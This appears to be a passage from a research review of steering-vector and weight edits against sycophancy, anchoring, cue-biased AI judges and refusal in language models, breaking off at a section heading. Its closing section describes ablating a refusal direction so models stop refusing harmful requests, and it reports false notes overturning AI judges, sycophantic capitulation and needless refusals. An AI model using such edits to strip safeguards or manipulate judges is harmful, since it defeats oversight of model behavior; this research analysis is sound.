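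Torop and colleagues found a way to detect inversion without generating text. They steer one head and measure whether later heads that also detect the concept move toward it or away from it. A score based on the average movement distinguished the 45 inverted vectors from 45 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91. They used the score to decide which signs to flip in inference-time intervention, a method that steers several heads at once. The flips improved results in 27 of 30 tests, which covered promoting and suppressing five concepts in three models. The three failures were all in Qwen 2.5 14B.

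## Does an edit against sycophancy spare agreement that is deserved?

A steering vector with the right sign can still remove too much agreement. Buchan showed this by comparing the flat Earth with the round Earth, as part of a larger experiment that put both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Both sides of 25 topics

Each prompt asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation, gave the user's opinion and asked for a yes or no. Buchan sampled 20 answers to each of the 50 statements. To get the steering vector, Buchan took the average layer-8 activation before answers that disagreed and subtracted the average before answers that agreed. The table shows how far agreement fell, as a percentage of its starting level, when Buchan added the vector with a coefficient of 2.

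| Kind of topic | Example of the two stances | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric opinions | Cats are better than dogs, or the reverse | 92% on one stance, 75% on the other |
| Opinions on which training may have left a preference | Remote work is better, or office work is | 65% and 25% |
| Common misconceptions | Humans use only 10% of their brains, or most of them | 24% and 20% |
| Settled facts | The Earth is flat, or it is round | 20% on the true stance, none on the false one |

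The edit passes the first row, which is a content reversal. Without steering, the model usually agreed with the user on either side of five of the six symmetric topics, so most of that agreement was undeserved. The vector removed it on both sides.

The second row is harder to judge because some of that agreement was probably the model's own opinion. The unsteered model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the reverse about as often. A test that presented only the pro-book stance would have counted this agreement as sycophancy.

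On the settled facts, the model endorsed the false stances less than 6% of the time even without steering. With steering, its endorsement of the true stances fell 20%, and these included the statements that vaccines do not cause autism and that the moon landing was real.

### Why did the facts hold up better than the opinions?

Buchan also compared statements with similar starting rates of agreement. On the topics where the model agreed with both sides, agreement started at 93.2% and fell by 88.9%. On correct facts, it started at 95.7% and fell by 14.3%. With a random direction, tested on some of the statements, the drops in the two groups differed by 7.3 points instead of 74.6.

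Buchan concludes that headroom can't explain the gap and that the vector doesn't push toward disagreement uniformly. But the two groups may have started far apart in log odds without the samples showing it, since twenty samples can't distinguish 99% agreement from 99.99%. The shift in log odds that takes agreement from 93.2% to 10.3% would take a statement affirmed 99.8% of the time to about 81%, close to the average of about 82% for correct facts after steering. A uniform push could therefore produce much of the gap if the model is much surer that the Earth is round than that cats are better than dogs. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, instead of counting sampled answers, would settle this.

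The geometry fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Buchan separately found the main directions of variation among activations before sycophantic agreement and before factual agreement, then measured how closely the two subspaces aligned. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, the similarity was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. The model therefore represents the two kinds of agreement differently at layer 8. But the steering vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces, with a ratio between 0.90 and 0.97, so steering with it could not affect one and spare the other.

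Buchan suggests two other explanations. How the push spreads through the rest of the answer may depend on the content, or individual attention heads may separate the two kinds of agreement more cleanly than their sum in the residual stream does. Steering single heads would help distinguish these explanations, because it should spare factual agreement only if the second is right.

An engineer can partly predict which topics the vector will affect. Buchan scored each topic by the lower of the model's agreement rates with the two opposing stances, so a high score means that the model agrees with whoever is speaking. This score correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.88, and predictions from the original topics correlated with the results on 12 new ones at 0.84. Part of the first correlation may come from how the effect is measured. If it is averaged over both stances, a topic on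 which the model accepts only one stance has about half as much agreement to lose. The prediction also clearly failed on a question about the ethics of zoos. The model agreed with the two sides 73% and 87% of the time, but steering reduced agreement by 24% instead of the predicted 72%.

The prompt also affected how much steering reduced agreement with correct facts. When Buchan replaced the casual framing with a neutral one, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. Adding the vector to these neutral prompts, with a coefficient of 1, cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%. Under the casual framing, the same test found a fall of only 3%, but agreement with correct facts was 78% at this setting in Buchan's separate sweep of coefficients, so the 3% may depend on which statements the test included. The neutral result is still a serious problem for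 anyone who leaves such an edit switched on, because the edit substantially reduced agreement with correct facts where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove.

These results come from one small model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

### Vectors built from roles

An engineer might avoid the yes-or-no signal by building a vector without comparing agreement with disagreement. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took ready-made vectors from the library released with *The Assistant Axis*. Each is the average activation while a model plays a role minus the average while it acts as its default assistant. They compared these with a standard contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector fitted on about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

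The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states a view and the model picks one of two answers. Kelkar and colleagues measured sycophancy as the log probability of the user's answer minus that of the other. Gemma 2 27B started at 1.01 on this measure and picked the user's answer 59.7% of the time, while Qwen 3 32B started at 3.00 and picked it 84% of the time.

| Vector | Gemma, change in log odds | Gemma, change in rate (points) | Qwen, change in log odds | Qwen, change in rate (points) |
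|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three critical roles achieved 68% of CAA's reduction in log odds on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because the roles' effects there were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average effect of random vectors of the same strength. On Qwen they were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond it, because almost any strong push made that model less sycophantic.

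To check for indiscriminate disagreement, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, the model gave the correct fact all 16 times. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it did so 13 times, and the other three answers were unclear.

This seems to contradict Buchan, but the test was much less sensitive. An edit that spoiled 20% of deserved agreement would still pass eight independent tests about 17% of the time. The AI grader also checked for the correct fact instead of a "yes", so an answer that opened by disagreeing with a true claim and then confirmed it could still pass. The steering was also milder. It left Qwen agreeing with the user at least 63% of the time, whereas Buchan's vector cut sycophantic agreement to about 10%.

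The CAA vector also scored 16 out of 16, so this result gives no reason to think that role vectors spare deserved agreement better than a vector fitted to sycophancy does.

Kelkar and colleagues also tried three conformist roles, Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator, which one might expect to increase sycophancy. On Gemma, which had plenty of room for an increase, the roles raised the log odds by an average of only 0.03. Qwen's high starting rate left less room, and the strongest Pacifist setting made Qwen repeat itself endlessly. The conformist roles have their own vectors, not the critical roles' vectors with the signs changed, so this isn't a coefficient reversal. The effect may be weak because the default assistant is already agreeable, so a vector from that default toward a peacekeeper adds little agreement.

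The geometry of the role vectors also did not match their names well. On Gemma, the Judge vector had a cosine of 0.65 with Peacekeeper, higher than with Skeptic or Devil's Advocate, yet Judge reduced sycophancy about ten times as much as Peacekeeper did. All the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17.

Two more roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy on Gemma when added and on Qwen when subtracted. The evidence that the sign matters is weak for Contrarian, whose effect was about 0.9 standard deviations beyond the random average on Gemma and 1.4 on Qwen. On Qwen, the tuning procedure may therefore have picked the sign that disrupted the model more. Scientist had a clearer effect on Gemma, at about 2.4 standard deviations.

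### Can the model still change its mind?

An edit against sycophancy could also make a model reject warranted corrections, which is a different cost from denying that the Earth is round.

Ma and colleagues used two kinds of follow-up to measure how much deserved agreement an edit against sycophancy removes. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one. Averaged over four sets of questions, four open models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers under unsupported pressure and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones when given evidence.

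Fine-tuning against pressure often made models respond worse to evidence. In three of the four models, it reduced yielding on all four sets but worsened at least one measure of updating on three of those sets. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a fact-checking set, where yielding fell by 33 percentage points and correction by evidence fell by 54. Training models both to resist pressure and to update on evidence reduced this conflict but did not remove it. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely yielded before training, and training against pressure made it yield more.

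These large losses came from changes to the weights. Ma and colleagues tested activation steering on only 120 questions, all from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering attention heads against yielding reduced yielding by 3.8 points and raised updating by 3.0. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of edit reduced yielding by 11.1 points but lowered updating by 2.7 points when the evidence came as a neutral note and by 5.3 when the user presented it. On a test this small, those changes amount to between two and five questions each, which is too few to establish or rule out a trade-off for steering.

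They also tried to separate the two behaviors geometrically by removing from the yielding vector its component along the updating vector, and vice versa. The number of settings that improved both measures of updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. Most settings still failed, and the changes were again only a few questions.

A weight edit by Shapira and colleagues gives stronger evidence that sycophancy and deserved agreement share mechanisms. In each of two models with billions of weights, they zeroed 1,000 that supported sycophancy. The edited models gave in to users less, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and kept most of their general abilities. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, even when their own first answers were wrong.

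The researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in the prompt. About a third of the selected weights were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. This suggests that sycophancy and warranted updating share some weights but not all. An edit that spares warranted updating may therefore be possible, but there is no particular reason to expect that from an edit found using sycophancy examples alone.

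Steering a few attention heads may be more selective. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that answered a TruthfulQA question and were then told "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish dialogues in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept one, then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate.

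The study mainly measured how often a right answer became wrong, and it reported changes from wrong to right only for the unedited Gemma-3-4B. Readers can work out those changes for the other conditions from the accuracies before and after the challenge.

| Model | Edit | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 41% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Selected heads steered | 34% | 39% |
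| Gemma-3-4B | Random direction in heads | 45% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 52% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Selected heads steered | 25% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random direction in heads | 43% | 17% |

In Llama, the edit halved harmful changes and left most of the helpful ones. In Gemma, helpful changes became more common. This is the best result for selectivity among these studies. However, a random direction also raised helpful changes in Gemma and reduced harmful ones in Llama, so some of the effect is probably noise or general disruption.

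The user's message was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the experiment did not reverse the content of the pressure or the behavior it favored. It tested whether the edit distinguishes good changes of answer from bad ones when the prompt offers no new evidence. A model can do well on this test by relying more on what it learned in training, and still ignore a document that proves its answer wrong.

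Genadi and colleagues also compared the sycophancy direction with a direction for truthful answers. Steering toward truthful answers made both first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave in to the user. The average cosine between the two directions across heads was −0.22, so resisting a user and knowing the answer seem to be largely separate in these models.

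### Is there a direction for giving in?

Steering against capitulation requires a direction that distinguishes a model about to give in from one about to hold firm. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. After a user pushed back, both models replaced right answers with wrong ones in over 40% of cases but corrected only about 13% of wrong answers.

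The researchers computed a direction from the residual stream just before the second answer by comparing cases in which the model gave in with cases in which it didn't. To keep the subject of a question from influencing the direction, they took differences within each question and then averaged them. In a pilot with 52 cases, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the cases used to fit it, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the fit, which is about the same as guessing.

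With several hundred cases per model, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The researchers had required at least 0.70 before trying an ablation, so they never ran one. The same method scored a perfect 1.00 in both models at detecting whether a prompt contained pushback.

The gap between these two scores matters for edits that use a pressure's displacement. The displacement from pushback is easy to find, but it mainly reflects whether someone has objected, and the prompt's length and format also contribute. It is present whether the model caves or keeps its answer, and whether the user is right or wrong. Removing it might reduce caving, but there is no reason to expect the model to still accept good corrections.

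Genadi and colleagues' probes, by contrast, reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma-3-4B's residual stream. Their examples included the model's second answer, and the selected heads attended heavily to phrases such as "My apologies", so the probes may have been detecting that the model had already started to give in. Steering along the residual-stream direction still barely changed the sycophancy rate, which was 41.2% with steering and 40.7% without. Model size may also matter, since Gupta and colleagues could separate cases where the model changed its answer from cases where it resisted, using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

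The two small models also gave in to different kinds of pushback. Qwen gave in more often to a bare "Are you sure?" than to a user who said the answer was upsetting, and Llama did the opposite. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An edit tested against one style of pushback in one model could therefore miss the style that another model gives in to most.

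### Agreement, deference and praise

"Sycophancy" may also cover several tendencies that need separate edits. According to Aamir and Bin Adil, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) used difference in means to separate genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. Kelkar and colleagues describe the result as causal, meaning that steering can change each separately.

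If so, Buchan might have found a vector that captured the difference between the subspaces by comparing sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, rather than all agreement with all disagreement. That vector would need its own two-sided test, because it could still depend on another difference between the two sets, such as whether the topic is a fact or an opinion.

Shapira and colleagues provide some independent evidence that there are separate kinds of sycophancy. Removing the weights behind factual sycophancy did not consistently reduce excessive praise for a user's work or excessive approval of a user's moral views. An edit that stops a model from accepting false answers may therefore leave it just as likely to flatter a user about a bad essay.

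Even within one benchmark, an edit can remove one form of sycophancy and leave another. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B on 45 choices between a principled answer and a sycophantic one, and accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. The share of errors that put the user's feelings ahead of sound reasoning fell, but the share that were hedged agreement rose from 27% to 64%. With so few errors, this shift is only suggestive. The benchmark also treats the less agreeable answer as correct every time, so it can't detect whether a model has become needlessly critical.

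### When the pressure is to disagree

None of the studies reviewed here applies an edit against sycophancy to a model that a prompt or training has pushed to be contrarian. The evidence on agreement therefore covers content reversal and some coefficient changes, but not behavior reversal.

Buchan's vector would probably have a bad effect, as happened when a system prompt and a subtracted vector both pushed Llama 2 away from corrigibility. Steering toward agreement instead might help, but Buchan tested only coefficients that reduce agreement.

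The effect of the head edit is harder to predict. Genadi and colleagues chose heads that attend to a user's doubts and to the model's own apologies. When a contrarian model rejects a user's correct statement, the user has expressed no doubt and the model has not apologized, so these heads may play little part in its answer. The edit could then neither help nor harm. But it could do damage if the same heads help the model detect a user's justified objection to its contrariness.

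Role vectors offer no obvious remedy for a contrarian model either. On Qwen, steering away from the Contrarian role reduced agreement with users rather than increasing it.

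## Do edits against inflated scores and numbers also work against deflated ones?

Researchers seldom have a prompt that reliably makes a model contrarian, but they can push an estimate or a score in either direction. They can shift an estimate with an irrelevant number that is too high or too low, and an essay's score with a note that praises or disparages the essay. However, favorable and unfavorable notes have very unequal effects on AI judges, which makes it harder to tell whether an edit works equally well against both.

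### Low and high anchors

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman showed people a number such as 10 or 65 before asking what share of United Nations members were African countries. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested language models with the same two numbers and other pairs 55 apart, and compared the answers under the high and low anchors. This comparison can't show whether both anchors had an effect, because the answers would differ even if only the high anchor moved them.

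Owusu and colleagues turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options: the correct value, a low anchor, a high anchor and six values across the range. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the anchors were 15 and 49. They put one of the anchors in a sentence about a slot machine before the question. Each anchor had its own control prompt, in which a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaced the number.

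The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the model, low anchors lowered the average estimate by 3.5% to 14.1% of the range of options, and high anchors raised it by 2.3% to 20.2%.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved in the expected direction under both anchors on 66% of the questions when it had nine answer options, but on 2% when it had two. A test with two options could therefore miss anchoring that works in both directions.

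### Tracing the pull through the model

Owusu and colleagues used circuit localization to find which parts of a model produce the pull. This method treats the model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and MLPs (blocks that process each token position separately). Edges carry one component's output to a later component, and a circuit is a set of edges that accounts for most of a behavior.

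The method needs a single number to explain. The researchers used

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option),

where a logit is the model's raw score for an answer letter before it becomes a probability. An anchor lowers m by making its own option more competitive.

For each edge, they estimated how much m would change if the edge's value switched between the control prompt and the anchored prompt. They ranked the edges by the size of this change, ignoring its sign, and kept the top few percent as the circuit C. To check the circuit, they combined the two runs, so that the edges in C had their control values and all the others had their anchored values. The share of the anchor's effect that this removes is

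f(C) = (m_C − m_anchored) / (m_control − m_anchored).

If m is 3 without the anchor, 1 with it and 2.8 in the combined run, the circuit accounts for 90% of the effect.

In each model, 66% to 71% of the top 5% of edges for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors. Two random sets of that size would share about 5%. The researchers then averaged f over circuits of every size, from no edges to all of them. Circuits found with low anchors and tested on high ones, or the reverse, averaged 0.931 to 0.981, within 0.04 of circuits found and tested with the same type of anchor. Random sets of edges averaged 0.25 to 0.33.

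That average is a poor guide to small circuits, because most of it comes from circuits that contain a large share of the network. Even a useless ranking scores about 0.25, since including every edge always removes the whole effect. An engineer would probably prefer to edit as few edges as possible, and the results for circuits with 5% of the edges are less even.

| Model | Low-anchor effect removed by low-anchor circuit | Low-anchor effect removed by high-anchor circuit | High-anchor effect removed by high-anchor circuit | High-anchor effect removed by low-anchor circuit |
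|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 69% | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 174% | 107% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 81% | 86% | 64% |

In the base models, it hardly mattered whether the researchers used high or low anchors to find the circuit. In the instruction-tuned models, small circuits found with low anchors removed only about half to two thirds of the high anchor's effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the high-anchor circuit overshot when tested on low anchors, making the anchor's option less competitive than with no anchor. High anchors changed m about twice as much as low ones, so they may simply have given a cleaner ranking of the edges.

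### Why copying would produce a shared circuit

A mechanism that copies the anchor would explain the overlap. Attention heads might bring the number 15 or 49 to the last position, and later components might then favor the option that matches it. This mechanism would be unsigned, because the same heads would handle both numbers, and the estimate would fall or rise depending only on whether the number was below or above the model's own answer.

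However, shared edges don't prove that the model copies, because a signed axis from "smaller" to "larger" could also use the same edges for both anchors, with values that change in opposite directions. A ranking that ignores signs would then select the same circuit for both. The choice of m doesn't separate the two explanations either, because m falls whenever the option for the current anchor gains on the correct one.

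If the anchor's effect lies on a signed axis, a fixed vector that corrects estimates that are too low would make high estimates even higher. If the model instead copies the anchor, the signal to remove changes with the number, so a single vector might not work well against either anchor. Comparing the signs of the changes along the shared edges would help show which explanation is right.

Resetting a circuit to its control values avoids this problem, but Owusu and colleagues used the reset to test the circuit, not as a remedy. The reset requires a matched prompt without the anchor. They also measured its effect on m, which is an imperfect guide to the estimates. For high anchors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between changes in m and changes in the estimates was only 0.18. They did not test prompts in which the number was relevant, and an edit that stops a model from copying numbers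 might also stop it from using a relevant number in a document.

Any such edit might need refitting after further training. The small low-anchor circuit from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct removed only 29% of the low anchor's effect in the base model, while the base model's own circuit removed 92%.

### Cues that lower scores more than they raise them

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI judges on answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, both without a cue and with seven kinds of cue, each in a favorable and an unfavorable version. The table shows the average change in Llama-3.1-8B's scores, which averaged 5.84 without a cue.

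| Cue | Favorable version | Change | Unfavorable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | Most rated the answer highly | −0.46 | Few rated it highly | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | An invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" tags | −0.79 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
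| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Raw, unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Claimed source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

On the test set, unfavorable cues lowered Llama's scores by an average of 0.853 points, while favorable ones raised them by 0.243. The second average excludes the two favorable cues that lowered scores. With all seven cues and the full data, the averages are −0.70 for unfavorable cues and +0.07 for favorable ones. The other six judges' scores also changed more with unfavorable cues. GPT-4.1's changed least, by averages of −0.36 and +0.02 on the test set.

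The rankings for raising and lowering scores differ. The claim of careful revision raised scores the most, but its unfavorable counterpart ranked only fifth at lowering them. Reviewers' disapproval lowered scores the most, and their approval also lowered them.

Approval could lower a score if the judge reacts to the presence of a note (the shared part) as well as its content (the signed part). If the contents of the two versions are equally strong, the presence of a reviewer's opinion would lower the score by about 1.0 point and its content would move the score by 0.55 either way, so even an approving opinion would lower the score. The presence of a revision note would add only 0.1, and its content would move the score by 0.67 either way.

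Limited room for scores to rise doesn't explain the imbalance well. GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 8.46 when told to be fair and 5.27 when told to be strict, yet favorable cues had almost no effect in either case. However, the strict instruction also reserved scores of 7 and above for exceptional answers, which may have created a lower ceiling.

The cues seem to be undue pressure, at least by human standards. Human raters compared answers with and without the cue for four of the seven kinds of cue, and their average ratings were within 0.04 of "equivalent" on a five-point scale.

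### How the cues move a judge's activations

Xu and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token in three open judges. On a two-dimensional map of Llama's activations, answers without a cue formed a tight cluster. Most answers with a cue lay in a distant region, whichever way the cue pushed, and the clusters didn't reflect the scores.

This looks like an unsigned signal that a cue is present, but the map can't show whether praise and criticism of the same kind move activations in the same or opposite directions. Its favorable cues were about revision and tone, and its unfavorable cues were about reviewers and identity, so no cue appeared in both versions. The cosine between the displacements caused by a cue's favorable and unfavorable versions would answer this more directly, but the researchers didn't report it for any cue.

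Much of the displacement may also have little effect on the score. A classifier on Llama's activations detected unfavorable cues with an AUROC of 0.97 but predicted whether the judge would lower its score with an AUROC of only 0.84. In small chat models, too, it is easier to detect pushback than to predict whether it will change the model's answer.

A single direction also captures only part of a cue's effect. For each of the five cues the researchers analyzed, the main direction explained 39% to 47% of the variation in displacements, and the top five directions together explained 83% to 89%.

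### Steering a judge down and back up

Xu and colleagues fit a steering vector using only answers whose score had moved by at least two points in the expected direction. On Llama, they then added the vector for an unfavorable cue to answers without a cue to see whether the scores would fall, and subtracted it from answers with that cue to see whether the scores would recover.

They measured the results with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which scores must move to turn one distribution into another. The last column of the table shows how much of the distance between cued and uncued scores was removed by subtraction on answers held out from the fit.

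| Unfavorable cue | Shift from its own vector | Shift from another cue's vector | Shift from a random vector | Distance removed by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 51% |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 54% |
| Revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 45% |

Each cue's own vector moved scores 6 to 11 times as far as a random vector of the same length, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. Another cue's vector had less than half the effect of the cue's own but still moved scores much further than a random one, so the cue vectors seem to overlap. Since all the swapped vectors came from unfavorable cues, the overlap could be a general direction toward lower scores or a signal that a cue is present. Swapping in a vector for a favorable cue would have helped distinguish these explanations.

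The researchers describe this control as bidirectional, but they reversed only the sign of the coefficient, and they changed the inputs at the same time. They never applied a vector fitted on unfavorable cues to answers with favorable ones, in the main experiments or the appendices. They tested subtraction only against the unfavorable versions of three cues. The favorable revision cue had its own vector, which raised scores when added to answers without a cue, but they did not subtract it from answers with the cue.

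A fixed vector would probably worsen the error caused by the favorable note. If subtracting the vector for the unfavorable revision note raises every score by 0.57, the amount that note takes off, an answer with the favorable note would score 1.34 points too high instead of 0.77.

A fixed vector could look better than it is when the cue is reviewers' opinions. Approving and disapproving notes both lower the score, so a vector that raised every score by half a point would reduce both errors. It would pass a content reversal, but that result would not show whether it also passes a behavior reversal, in which the two notes move the score in opposite directions.

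### Which side is stronger?

Brown and colleagues gave false notes to judges that could run code and inspect files. False claims of failure usually did more harm here too, but the gap varied between datasets.

| Dataset | Correct passes overturned by a note alleging failure | Correct fails overturned by a note alleging success |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres (databases) | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
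| AJ-Bench Deep Search (web research) | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 21% | 36% |

With SWE-bench Verified excluded, notes alleging failure overturned at least twice as large a share of correct verdicts in all four judges. The researchers suspect that SWE-bench Verified is an exception because its data leaked, or because the agents' records show passing tests, which a judge would find hard to dismiss. If so, the strength of a pressure would depend partly on the evidence against it.

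Brown and colleagues also tried a one-sided remedy, a second pass that checked failing verdicts and overturned those that cited no specific failure. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this reduced harmful changes of verdict only from 18% to 16%, but it kept nearly all the helpful ones. An instruction to distrust any earlier verdict, pass or fail, reduced harmful changes to 5% but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

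Accepting examples in a judge's prompt can shift its verdicts more than rejecting examples do. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a Llama-3.1-8B judge four worked examples, each accepting or rejecting an answer. They changed only the examples and had the judge review the same 200 answers each time. The answers came from NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos. The judge accepted 55% to 58% of them when one or two of the four examples were accepting, and 86% when three were. Human annotators accepted 56.5%.

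On MSVD-QA, another video dataset, three accepting examples raised the judge's acceptance rate to 83%, while humans accepted 63.5% of answers. Three rejecting examples left the rate at 64%. The extra acceptances did not make the judge more accurate. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward acceptance, so rejecting examples must first cancel that lean. Their data don't clearly support this. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the humans did, and its acceptance rate had more room to fall than to rise. Many answers may instead have been just below the judge's threshold for acceptance, with few just above it. Equal and opposite pushes inside the model would then change different numbers of verdicts. The researchers did not record the gap between the scores for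 "Yes" and "No", which would show whether this happened.

The imbalance may also be less general than it seems. Only one set of examples leaned toward accepting and only one toward rejecting, and the accepting set contained a different mix of question types. In a separate test with a single example, the imbalance on MSVD-QA reversed. Acceptance averaged about 7 points lower with a rejecting example than with none, and less than 1 point higher with an accepting one. But the example could also change the generated answers in that test, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

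An engineer therefore can't assume that judges are generally too harsh or too lenient. Notes contain claims about the work, while worked examples may change how likely the judge is to output "Yes" to any question.

### How unequal pressures distort a test

Suppose an edit removes 60% of any cue's effect. With Llama's averages from the test set, the effect of unfavorable cues shrinks from −0.853 to −0.341 and that of favorable cues from +0.243 to +0.097. The edit removes 0.51 points from the unfavorable effect and 0.15 from the favorable one, so it looks 3.5 times as effective against unfavorable cues. If we compare the remaining errors, it looks better against favorable cues. The edit treats both alike, which we can see by comparing the percentage removed from each.

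Percentages are not useful when a pressure barely changes the score. On a single benchmark with 500 questions, the standard error of the average change in Llama's scores was about 0.07, so a test of that size could miss an improvement of 0.15. For GPT-4.1, favorable cues raised scores by only 0.02 on average, so an edit had almost nothing to remove.

Unequal pressures can also make a lopsided edit look useful. If two equally common pressures move scores by −a and +b, adding c to every score leaves errors of c − a and c + b. The average squared error is smallest when

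c = (a − b)/2.

For Llama, c is 0.305, and both errors become 0.548 points in size. The average squared error falls by 24%, but favorable cues now inflate scores more than twice as much as before. Answers without any cue also gain an unwarranted 0.3 points.

The imbalance can affect how the vector is fitted as well as how it is tested. A favorable citation cue that raises Llama's average by 0.02 probably produces few of the two-point increases that Xu and colleagues required for fitting. A vector fitted to so few examples could fail against unfavorable cues because it is noisy, even if both versions of the cue act along the same line in activation space.

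Using pressures of similar strength would reduce these problems. The revision notes are already fairly well matched, at +0.77 and −0.57, and Xu and colleagues fitted a vector to each. Subtracting each vector from answers with the other note would test behavior reversal directly.

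## Do refusing and complying share one control?

Chat models can err in both directions when deciding whether to refuse, as AI judges can when scoring. They can carry out a harmful request (undue compliance) or turn down a harmless one (needless refusal). *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows Llama 2 7B refusing to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, apparently because of the word "kill".

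If a single direction controls both faults, adding a fixed amount along it to correct one should worsen the other. Suppose a model refuses every request whose position along that direction is above 0. The question about the lights is at 1 and a harmful request in innocent wording is at −1, so the model wrongly refuses the first and answers the second. Adding 2 to every position makes the model refuse both, and subtracting 2 makes it answer both. No fixed addition can correct both errors, because the harmless request stays above the harmful one.

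### One direction and two operations

The idea of a single control comes mainly from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found each model's refusal direction by subtracting its mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Ablating the direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests.

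Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient for refusal, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary. Pressing the button on a fire alarm is sufficient to make it ring but not necessary, since smoke can also set it off. The alarm needs power to ring, but restoring the power doesn't set it off. If a direction passes both tests, that is strong evidence that it controls refusal.

Arditi and colleagues' results don't show that adding or ablating the refusal direction is sign-symmetric. They added it on harmless requests and ablated it on harmful ones, so each edit caused an error instead of correcting one. If the direction works as they describe, adding it would reduce undue compliance but increase needless refusal, and ablating it would do the opposite. They also chose each model's direction from many candidates, partly for its ability to induce refusal when added and prevent it when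 ablated. Their results show that such directions exist, but not that every direction fitted to refusals would have both effects.

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), adding a direction to a Gemma model's activations raised its refusal of disguised harmful requests from 7% to about 34%. Subtracting the direction from a version of the model trained to resist such requests did not undo the training. The direction could cause some refusals, but the trained model didn't seem to depend on it, at least at the strength tested. Because the two tests used different versions of the model, they don't isolate the effect of reversing the direction's sign.

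### Eleven directions that act alike only when added

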